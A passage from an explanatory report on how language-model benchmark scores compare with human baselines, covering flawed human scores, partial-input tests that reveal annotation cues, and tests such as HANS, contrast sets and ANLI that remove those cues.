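With 1,000 examples, still fifty times as many as the workers had, BERT was behind on all three. Conventions may not account for all of its lead, because a model also has to learn the task itself from its training examples, while people mostly know how to do it already. On MultiNLI, another inference dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.8% when it was trained on 500 examples instead of 393,000. Conventions alone are unlikely to explain that 25-point drop.

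A second comparison used only the test items on which all five workers agreed, since vague instructions should matter less there. BERT's lead on QQP shrank from 8.9 points to 3.1. On MRPC, BERT went from 4.6 points ahead to 1.3 behind, and on QNLI from 1.5 ahead to 1.5 behind. Unclear instructions therefore probably account for much of BERT's lead on these tasks. However, some of the change may come from the selection, because dropping the items the workers disagreed on is likely to raise their scores more than BERT's.

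Human scores also depend on who takes the test. On CoLA, which tests whether people or models can judge if a sentence is grammatically acceptable, the crowdworkers scored 66.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. BigBird's 65.4 was one point below the crowdworkers' score but almost six points below the students'.

### A hundred items and five votes

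*SuperGLUE* (2019) followed Nangia and Bowman's method but paid workers more, an average of $23.75 an hour. Workers labelled up to 30 practice examples for each task, and only those who scored at or above the median continued. Five workers then labelled each of 100 test items, or all 146 for WSC, a task about what pronouns refer to. For four tasks, *SuperGLUE* reused human scores from other papers, including Nangia and Bowman's score for RTE, a small inference task.

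The next table combines details that Declerck and colleagues collected on SuperGLUE's eight main tasks. The last column gives the best score among the five leading systems of 2023.

| Task | Test items people answered | Pay per hour | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CommitmentBank | 100 of 250 | $23.75 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | 100 of 500 | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
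| WSC | 146 of 146 | $23.75 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 of 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC | 166 of 166 | not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |

On most tasks, people and systems answered different sets of items, which Declerck and colleagues call the most glaring problem. Testing people on a random sample of items makes their score noisier but doesn't systematically lower it. On BoolQ, where people answered 89 of 100 items correctly, the margin of error is about six points in either direction, so the systems' 3.4-point lead could be due to chance. Sampling error can't explain the systems' two largest leads, on MultiRC and ReCoRD, because people answered the whole test for both.

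Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered the human score on ReCoRD. Workers earning $3.60 an hour may well have hurried, but nobody has varied the pay while keeping the task the same to see how much the score changes.

For MultiRC, where four native speakers voted on each item, the labels suggest another explanation. One passage summarises a thriller in which two men agree, or seem to agree, to exchange murders, and the question is who "the two" intended victims are. The gold labels mark "Miriam and Bruno's father" as correct, but also "Bruno's father" alone and "Guy's wife" alone. A careful reader could reasonably reject an answer that names only one victim. Declerck and colleagues found that such cases are very common, and think they may have lowered the human score. If incomplete answers usually count as correct, a model trained on the labels can learn to accept them and gain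 points that careful readers lose.

Other MultiRC labels contradict each other. In one example, an art collector died at 81, and the gold label is correct for "At the age of 81" but incorrect for "81". Labels like these should lower human and model scores about equally, unless the model has memorised them, so they can't explain much of a 7.8-point lead.

On most of these tasks, the human score comes from the combined answers of a small group of workers. This favours people, because a typical worker would probably score lower. WiC is an exception, because its human score is an average of individual results.

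The task in WiC is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its creators gave the human test-takers no dictionary definitions, on the assumption that the examples, taken from dictionaries and similar resources, would make the difference clear. To check this, Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022. The majority agreed with the gold label on only three. Of the 24 people who answered the item on "fall", 17 said that the word means different things in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but the gold label is "same meaning". Across all six items, 52% of the votes matched the gold labels, about what guessing would achieve.

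Six items are too few to estimate an error rate, and half of them also appear in Declerck and colleagues' list of problematic cases. People also still outscored the systems on WiC. The experiment shows that a human score can depend on definitions the test-takers never saw, but it doesn't explain any above-human score.

Before releasing SuperGLUE, its designers collected human baselines for several tasks that they then left out because BERT already outscored people or came too close. On PAWS-Wiki, a paraphrase task, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. They described their human baselines as conservative and noted that the scores depended on how clear the instructions were and on the workers' engagement and ability. When SuperGLUE was released, people led by nearly 20 points on average, partly because the designers had chosen tasks on which people did better.

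Those human scores stayed fixed while the systems improved, so a low human score can explain why models passed it too early, but not why they improved. Declerck and colleagues list many defects in the human scores but don't measure how many points each one accounts for, and they don't claim that people are better than the models. Of the studies here, only the retest by Miller and colleagues shows how much a human score rises when the test-takers are motivated and have practised, and it covers one dataset.

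### Newer standards and a newer comparison

Many benchmarks have no human score. In the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 146 benchmark papers presented a human baseline and 305 did not. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that readers can't fully interpret a claim about a model's capability without a human baseline on tasks where they would expect one.

Recent guidance addresses many of the gaps in the older baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers must also describe the conditions of the human test and any differences from the model's test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the model. It proposes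 a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

Giving people the same instructions as a zero-shot model is easy and makes the comparison fairly even, provided that the test wasn't in the model's training data. Matching a label-trained model's preparation is hardly possible, since nobody will study 364,000 pairs of Quora questions. The meaning of "above human" also depends on which people are tested. A representative sample of adults would be a sensible baseline for everyday reading but a very low one for accounting.

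Barton (2026), a researcher at Mercor, reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that the company hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked through four scenarios based on closing a company's books at the end of a month. Each involved finding the right figures in a set of files, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results. The accountants scored about 37% on average, with a range of 0% to about 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

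Mercor sells expert-made data and adapted the tasks from a benchmark it runs, so it benefits from interest in both. Barton is still open about the comparison's limits. The tasks were simplified from ones designed to make AI models fail. Their requirements were easy to miss and built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin a score. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company, and the study didn't test work such as talking to clients. One of the writers defended the hidden traps as realistic, but said "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

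These conditions probably lowered the accountants' scores, and consulting colleagues or having more time might have raised them considerably. But the conditions don't make the model's result less accurate by the benchmark's own standard, and its 63-point lead over the average accountant is far larger than the few points in dispute on SQuAD or SuperGLUE.

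## How much of a benchmark can be answered without doing the task?

A partial-input test estimates how many items a model can answer without doing the task. Researchers hide a part of each item that the task depends on, train or prompt a model on the rest, and compare its score with the score expected from guessing. In natural language inference, they usually hide the premise. Nobody can tell whether "A woman is sleeping" follows from a premise they haven't read, so a model that sees only hypotheses should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

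Always giving the most common label scores 34.3% on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, which takes its premises from sources such as stories, letters and phone calls, fastText scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports similar results for a neural network, which scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI.

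Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. As a rough correction, suppose the classifier knows the answer to some items and guesses the rest. The share it knows is then

(score − guessing) / (1 − guessing)

which has the same form as kappa. For fastText this comes to about 50% on SNLI and 29% on MultiNLI. Gururangan and colleagues describe two thirds of SNLI as solvable from artifacts, but half is a fairer figure for what the hypotheses give away.

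### Quick ways to write a sentence

SNLI's crowdworkers had to write three sentences for every caption, and Gururangan and colleagues trace the cues to a few shortcuts they used. Workers wrote true sentences by removing detail, such as replacing exact numbers with "some" or "at least" and leaving out people's gender. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailment pairs, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. Workers wrote sentences that might be true by adding a reason or a purpose. One wrote that the woman selling bamboo sticks was doing it "to help provide for her family", and the example in the instructions had puppies running "to catch a stick". These additions make neutral hypotheses longer, and about half of all hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

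Workers who had to write a false sentence about a photo often added a negation, but they also described people as sleeping, since that contradicts almost any activity. Poliak and colleagues list ten words that strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI, and three of them are "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". "Cat" is also on the list, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so a classifier has to learn many small patterns in the workers' word choices.

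Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets, and on six the classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. Three of the five datasets for which people only labelled existing pairs showed no gain. This supports the idea that writing hypotheses to fit a label creates the cues, but those three datasets have at most about 10,000 pairs each, so the classifier also had much less to learn from.

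Two datasets built by software show that cues can have other origins. In FN+, a program made each hypothesis by replacing a word in the premise, which produced ungrammatical sentences like "That is the road the system works". Bad grammar was a sign that the hypothesis didn't follow from the premise. In SPR, the classifier scored 86.6% without premises, higher than the 80.6% that the best published system had scored with them. A reader can judge many SPR hypotheses, such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", without a premise.

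Poliak and colleagues therefore distinguish background knowledge about the world from irregularities in the data. People also have background knowledge, such as that experts are sentient, so only the irregularities can give a model an advantage over them.

### Exams without the questions

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with the questions hidden and only the answer options shown. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The prompts contained between 5 and 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest lead was 33 points, when LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's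 right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style.

To check for memorised answers, Balepur and colleagues showed the models each question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options or with no options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models almost never beat the baseline. The researchers also asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing the options, for example by noticing that one was unlike the others.

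Training a model to answer from the options alone uncovers more cues than prompting it. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model Qwen3-4B this way and tested it on items it hadn't trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training. The next table compares their results with fastText's and adds the correction for guessing.

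| Benchmark | Hidden part | Score | Guessing | Share beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | premise | 67.0% | 34.3% | 50% |
| MultiNLI | premise | 53.9% | 35.4% | 29% |
| MMLU | question | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | question | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | question | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | question and image | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | question | 83% | 50% | 66% |
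| GoldenSwag | text to continue | 93% | 25% | 91% |

The answer options in MMLU, which draws on real exams for people, reveal the least about which one is correct. MMLU-Pro's options reveal more, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag cleaned to reduce such problems. Prompted models were worse at answering it from the options alone, but the trained classifier scored higher on it (93%) than on the original (87%).

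Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found that after removing the exam items one model could often answer from the options alone, a better model could still answer many of the rest that way. He used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% correctly without seeing the questions. He showed it each item's options eight times in different orders, and it was right all eight times on 1,419 items, where chance predicts about 0.2. Removing the items it could often answer this way left 8,128. Haiku then scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected by chance, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

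A blind score above 25% can also come from a preference for one letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A on 92% of items, and A was the right answer slightly more often than the other letters. After Ovcharov corrected for letter preferences, four of the 18 models not used in the cleaning scored well above chance. GPT-5.6 was 26.5 points above chance and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 24.0 points above, while the other 14 models were within about 3 points of chance.

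GPT-5.6 probably did this using knowledge of Ukrainian law. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "Perform various everyday transactions", which is not the wording of the Ukrainian civil code. Someone who knows the code can tell them apart without the question. Searching Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option gave the correct answer only 12.8% of the time, so the model was doing more than recognising quotations, and Ovcharov found no sign that it had memorised the exam. He didn't test lawyers, who might also do well. On another legal exam, LEXam, the models scored at chance because its options are phrases like "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question.

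### A truth test that rewards "No"

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In the original study (*TruthfulQA*, 2021), people and models answered in their own words, and people were truthful 94% of the time and the best model 58%. Many researchers have instead used a multiple-choice version with one right answer and several wrong ones.

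Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that two simple rules can find most of the right answers on this version. One rule eliminates any answer that implies another, since only one can be right. For "Can water be turned into wine?", the options include "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" and "Yes, water can be turned into wine". The first implies the second, so the rule eliminates the first. The other rule picks the odd one out, which here is the only "No". Turner calculated that combining the rules would give 79.6% accuracy on a sample of 256 questions without reading any of them, compared with about 22% for guessing. A program that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the rules got two thirds right.

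The benchmark's creators responded to a draft of Turner's analysis in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), which introduced a version with one right and one wrong answer per question, matched in length and format where possible. They argued that models had probably not been using the odd-one-out rule. If models had been using the extra options as hints, capable models should have done better on the old version, but nearly all did better on the new one. This is weak evidence, since guessing is right half the time with two answers and less than a quarter of the time with five or six. A model could lose some useful hints and still score higher because it had fewer wrong answers to choose from. Evans and colleagues also point out that in the original scoring method the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

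The new version has its own cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that picks out true answers 68.9% of the time without the questions, using six surface features that include length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, presumably because it is natural to answer a question about a misconception by denying it. The researchers removed pairs until the classifier was close to chance, which left 476 of 790. Fourteen open models kept nearly the same ranking on the remaining pairs (a rank correlation of 0.915), so their differences don't seem to come mainly from these six cues, though all of them could still have gained from the cues by similar amounts.

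### Do models use the cues?

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which fastText labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three inference models, given both premise and hypothesis, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, or cues in the hypothesis that hint at the label. However, items with misleading or missing cues may also be harder to understand. Without human scores on both sets, we can't tell how much of the 20.7-point gap comes from the cues.

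The same problem appears in a larger study of language models, *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) gave their classifiers the full input but made them too simple to do the tasks. The classifiers used logistic regression on counts of single words and word pairs, along with measures such as readability. The kappa for agreement with the gold labels was above 0.2 on 9 of 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on a test about corporate lobbying and another about spatial inference.

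Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared how well 44 language models did on the items the classifiers got right and on those the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the first group, the predictable items, but none of these differences was significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing 11 model families. They call the evidence inconclusive and mention that the predictable items might just be easier.

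A better test changes the premise so that the cue points to the wrong label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI and chose items that a hypothesis-only model or a crude word-counting model got right. They rewrote each premise to make a different label correct and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the girl sits on an ox in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

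A model that ignored premises would keep giving the old labels and score close to zero. RoBERTa averaged about 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items, so it was clearly reading the premises. A word-counting model that saw the whole item scored 16%. But RoBERTa had scored 91% on the ordinary test, and it managed only 42% when the edit turned a neutral item into an entailment, probably because the extra details people add to neutral sentences still made it favour "neutral" after the new premise had confirmed them. "They don't" in the paper's title should perhaps be "they mostly don't". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and found that some models still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

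Exams allow a similar check without any rewriting. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) proposes pairing each question with the options from another. A model that relies on the options will still pick the one originally marked correct more often than chance, while a model that depends on the question should fall to chance.

### Working out the missing question

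A model that answers from the options alone may be inferring the question rather than just spotting a cue. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it could infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, showing them the answer options without the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering improved their options-only scores in 15 of 36 cases. The paper also sorted 180 pieces of the models' written reasoning by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 for being the "messiest" number, but the models more often recalled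 facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question was. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong answer.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks because a question invented to fit a wrong answer can hardly match the real one. A large difference would appear even if the models chose an answer first and made up a question afterwards. The 83% alone is more informative. In a similar analysis of 43 right answers in *Artifacts or Abduction*, LLaMA-2's invented questions matched the real ones only 42% of the time, so newer models seem much better at reconstructing questions. Written reasoning may also not reflect how a model reached its answer, though these traces passed several standard checks.

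In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) turned the distinction into a rule for auditing benchmarks. An item has a shortcut only if models can both answer it from the options alone and do so while inferring a question that differs from the real one. The rule flagged 21% of the items in one of the 12 benchmarks they audited.

The rule treats a matching question as a sign of reasoning, but it could also be a sign of memory. *From Small to Large* (2026) uses almost the same test to check whether models have memorized a benchmark. The strongest of 12 current models reconstructed about 25% of the questions in medical exams from the four options, and models that did this more often also scored higher on the exams. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could the simpler idea that models with more medical knowledge are better at guessing what a question was about. Testing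 models on questions written after their training would help separate the two explanations, because the models couldn't have memorized those questions.

### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose hiding the options instead of the question. In their method, called answer matching, the model answers in its own words and a second language model decides whether that answer matches the reference answer. On the questions they checked by hand, answer matching agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. They also tested models on the questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, that were specific enough to answer without options. Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model got 60%.

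A fall of this size can happen even if the models never used cues in the options. On a four-option test, someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% on average. Options also let test-takers check their work. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually try to solve the problem first, then try again if their answer isn't listed. Weaker models seem to need this help more. In *From Small to Large*, removing the options widened the gap between large models and the same companies' smaller ones from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

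The options in a multiple-choice test also help people. If the people in the human baseline saw the options, removing them for both people and models may not shrink a model's lead. Chandak and colleagues measured how well models produce answers but did not compare them with people.

### What the score leaves open

Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs". A high score shows that a model could answer from cues, but not that a model that sees the whole item does so. Chandak and colleagues make the same point about their classifier.

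A low score on a hypothesis-only test doesn't rule out cues either, because some cues depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. Many entailed hypotheses in SNLI reuse words from the premise, so a model could gain points by counting shared words. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites studies in which newer models still exploit such overlap.

The gap between a model's scores on full and partial inputs can also mislead. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced items that people wrote to fool models. In the two later rounds, RoBERTa did little better with the premise than without it. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of the items rather than to the model learning to ignore premises, since training on the same data gave good results on MultiNLI.

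Above-human scores depend most on how a model handles the items it is unsure about. Suppose a model reads every premise, labels 80% of items confidently and correctly, and narrows the other 20% to two labels. If it guesses between the two, it scores 90%. If it follows cues in the hypothesis that favour the right label 70% of the time, it scores 94%. The 4-point difference is about the size of the best model's lead over individual annotators on SNLI. This model would also do well on Srikanth and Rudinger's edited items wherever the new premise made the answer clear. A model can therefore use the premise on every item while its whole lead over people comes from cues. To find out whether this is true of real models, researchers have to change the cues and check whether the lead remains. Experiments from November 2026 do this by removing words from the items.

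## Do scores fall when the cues are taken away?

An ordinary test item rarely shows whether a model used a cue, because the cue usually points to the correct answer. Researchers have therefore built tests in which the cue points to a wrong answer. Many of the best-known results come from models that are years out of date, and current models do much better on some of these tests.

### Sentences that share all their words

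In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule gives the correct label for 89% of the pairs it applies to.

The HANS test is designed to catch models that assume a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 items each, and this rule gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Some templates target narrower versions of the rule, such as assuming that any unbroken stretch of the premise must be true.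 "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four answered "entailment" almost every time. They were nearly perfect on the half of the test items where the rule gives the right label, and mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on the items that only swapped subject and object.

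The researchers then added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS. It had therefore been able to learn the grammar, but MultiNLI had rarely required it to. Its MultiNLI score hardly changed, rising from 84.1% to 84.4%, so a model can rely heavily on a shortcut that adds almost nothing to its benchmark score.

A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 84.6% on that benchmark and 9.5% on the HANS items where word overlap is misleading. Training designed to discourage shortcuts raised the score on those HANS items to 54.3%, with large differences between runs, and lowered the MultiNLI score by only 0.9 points. If word overlap had added several points to the MultiNLI score, the loss should have been larger, although the retrained models may have replaced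 it with other cues.

Large language models largely avoid this problem. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o with only instructions, and it scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS. A BERT model trained on labels scored 84% and 52%. After a correction for guessing, the HANS scores were 64% for GPT-4o and 4% for BERT. Small language models can still fail. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

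McCoy and colleagues also tested people on part of HANS. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. GPT-4o (2024) therefore outscored the crowdworkers, and word overlap can't explain its lead because relying on that cue doesn't raise the overall score on HANS. GPT-4o still scored well below the linguists.

### Small edits that change the answer

HANS sentences are artificial. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets, which start from real test items. Researchers who knew a dataset well, often its creators, made small changes to its test items that usually changed the right answer. They left most of the wording alone, so any cues in it now pointed to the wrong label. Srikanth and Rudinger later did much the same with SNLI premises.

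The question in one item from MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, is how often a man drinks. In the original passage he is "now a dissolute alcoholic", so "every other night" is a likely answer. The edited passage describes a man who "keeps very healthy habits", which makes the same answer unlikely.

Gardner and colleagues edited test items from ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. For four datasets, team members who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 original items and an edited version of each.

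| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (does a statement support a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a paragraph to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

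BERT almost tied with people on IMDb, but fell nearly ten points behind them after small edits to the reviews. A model's apparent equality with people can therefore depend on regularities in the test items. None of the four models was ahead of people before the edits, so the experiment doesn't show a model losing a lead, but a lead of a few points could disappear in the same way.

Some edits removed the help from cues but also made items harder. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, the editors added reasoning steps to some questions and changed the order of events in others. The model's F1 score was 67.5% on questions with added steps and 47.3% on those with reordered events, so the added steps don't explain most of the fall in scores. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failure shows that a model has not learned the right rule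 for items like these, but a model that passes may still fail on edits nobody tried.

### Items written to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) had crowdworkers look for a model's weaknesses. A worker received a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit that label, and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each hypothesis that seemed to fool the model, and a third settled disagreements. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model for the workers to fool.

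One passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage. The model answered "entailment", perhaps because of the shared words.

RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 90.8% on MultiNLI but only 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing gives 33%. This drop greatly exaggerates the model's weakness, because the ANLI test sets contain only items that fooled a model. In the third round, workers were trying to cause errors, but only 8.6% of their hypotheses produced a confirmed one. Models similar to the one the workers targeted will do badly on a collection of its errors. ANLI is therefore more useful as a source of hard items with weaker cues than as a measure of how much cues raise scores.

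The test sets also included items by workers who wrote nothing for the training data. RoBERTa trained on all the available data scored 49.7% on these items and 53.7% on the whole test. *Adversarial NLI* calls such differences negligible, and the items may simply be harder. But a four-point gap would matter in a dispute over an above-human score.

Newer models score higher on ANLI. In *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), the best of six Llama and Mistral models of up to 405 billion parameters scored no more than 70% on the third round. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) reported averages over all three rounds of 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7. A RoBERTa model trained on ANLI averaged 56.1%.

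The order of Grok and RoBERTa reverses on MultiNLI, where a smaller RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI's labels scored 87.8% and Grok scored 71.8%. Learned conventions would produce a gap like this, since Grok was given no examples of how the annotators label. They can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen was also given no examples and scored 88.9%. Grok's scores cover only 400 items from each test.

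### The same puzzle in other words

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the validation sentences of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, without changing the answers. WinoGrande developed from an older kind of puzzle. In a classic example, a trophy won't go into a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the task is to say which of the two is too big. WinoGrande replaces the ambiguous word with a blank and gives two options. Gevers and colleagues moved the blank to the end of the sentence. We could reword the classic puzzle in the same style as "The trophy didn't fit in the brown suitcase because of the large size of the ___".

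All 18 models, which date from 2022 to 2024, scored lower on the reworded sentences. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%. Gevers and colleagues found little sign that memorised sentences caused the drop.

However, the scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, the researchers filled in each option and measured the probability the model assigned to the words that followed. In the reworded sentences, nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the option itself. The new method therefore compares two different words rather than the same words in two contexts, and a model could choose "suitcase" simply because it assigns that word a higher probability in general. Gevers and colleagues think the new method is a better test of whether models understand the sentence, but they also suggest that it may explain the drop.

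Models also change their answers when a question is merely paraphrased. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with their answers to five paraphrases of each, and most models were inconsistent. If the original wording had no special advantage, models should gain about as many points from these changes as they lose. This inconsistency therefore doesn't explain why all 18 models did worse on WinoWhat, but the change of scoring method might.

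### Are the altered items fair?

An altered item may be unnatural or have the wrong label, in which case a lower score is weak evidence that a model relied on cues. HANS contains awkward sentences such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", and crowdworkers scored 16 points lower on it than on MultiNLI. But they did about equally well when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it wasn't (77%), so awkward sentences don't explain why the models of 2019 were almost always right in the first case and mostly wrong in the second.

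Human scores on contrast sets roughly show how much harder the edited items are. People lost 6.8 points on Quoref, nearly half of the model's loss of 15.1. On IMDb they lost only 0.4 points, so the edits there made the items barely harder for people.

Wrong labels are a greater risk when people write items to fool a model, because a mislabeled hypothesis will often appear to fool it. Across ANLI, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of hypotheses, but checkers confirmed an error on only 9.5%, so about half of the apparent errors were unconfirmed. An expert still found 3% to 4% of the checked items ambiguous or debatable. One of the three checkers chose neutral even for the melee weapons item.

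Unaltered benchmarks have debatable labels too. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI items on which their largest Llama model had been marked wrong, and found that all 40 were at least somewhat open to interpretation. On one item, 31 of 100 annotators had given the model's answer. On another, the model agreed with the majority of annotators but not with the gold label. A model may therefore score lower on an altered test partly because it agrees with fewer of the debatable labels there.

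### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis altered items far more drastically. They deleted whole classes of words but kept the original labels, even though earlier work had found that people often could no longer answer such items. Without its nouns, the caption "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" becomes "A smiling costumed is holding an". These items are unnatural on purpose, so that is not a flaw in the test. The important result is how much of its score a model keeps on different kinds of items.

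Their measure, *R*, is the share of a model's above-chance score that it keeps:

*R* = 100 × (*s*<sub>altered</sub> − *c*) / (*s*<sub>intact</sub> − *c*)

Here *s* is the score on altered or intact items and *c* is the score expected from guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and 72.8% without nouns, and guessing among three labels gives 33.3%. Then

*R* = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

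An *R* of 100 means that the model's score did not drop, and 0 means that it fell to chance. RoBERTa kept almost three quarters of its above-chance score on MultiNLI when all nouns were removed, but only 24% on ANLI.

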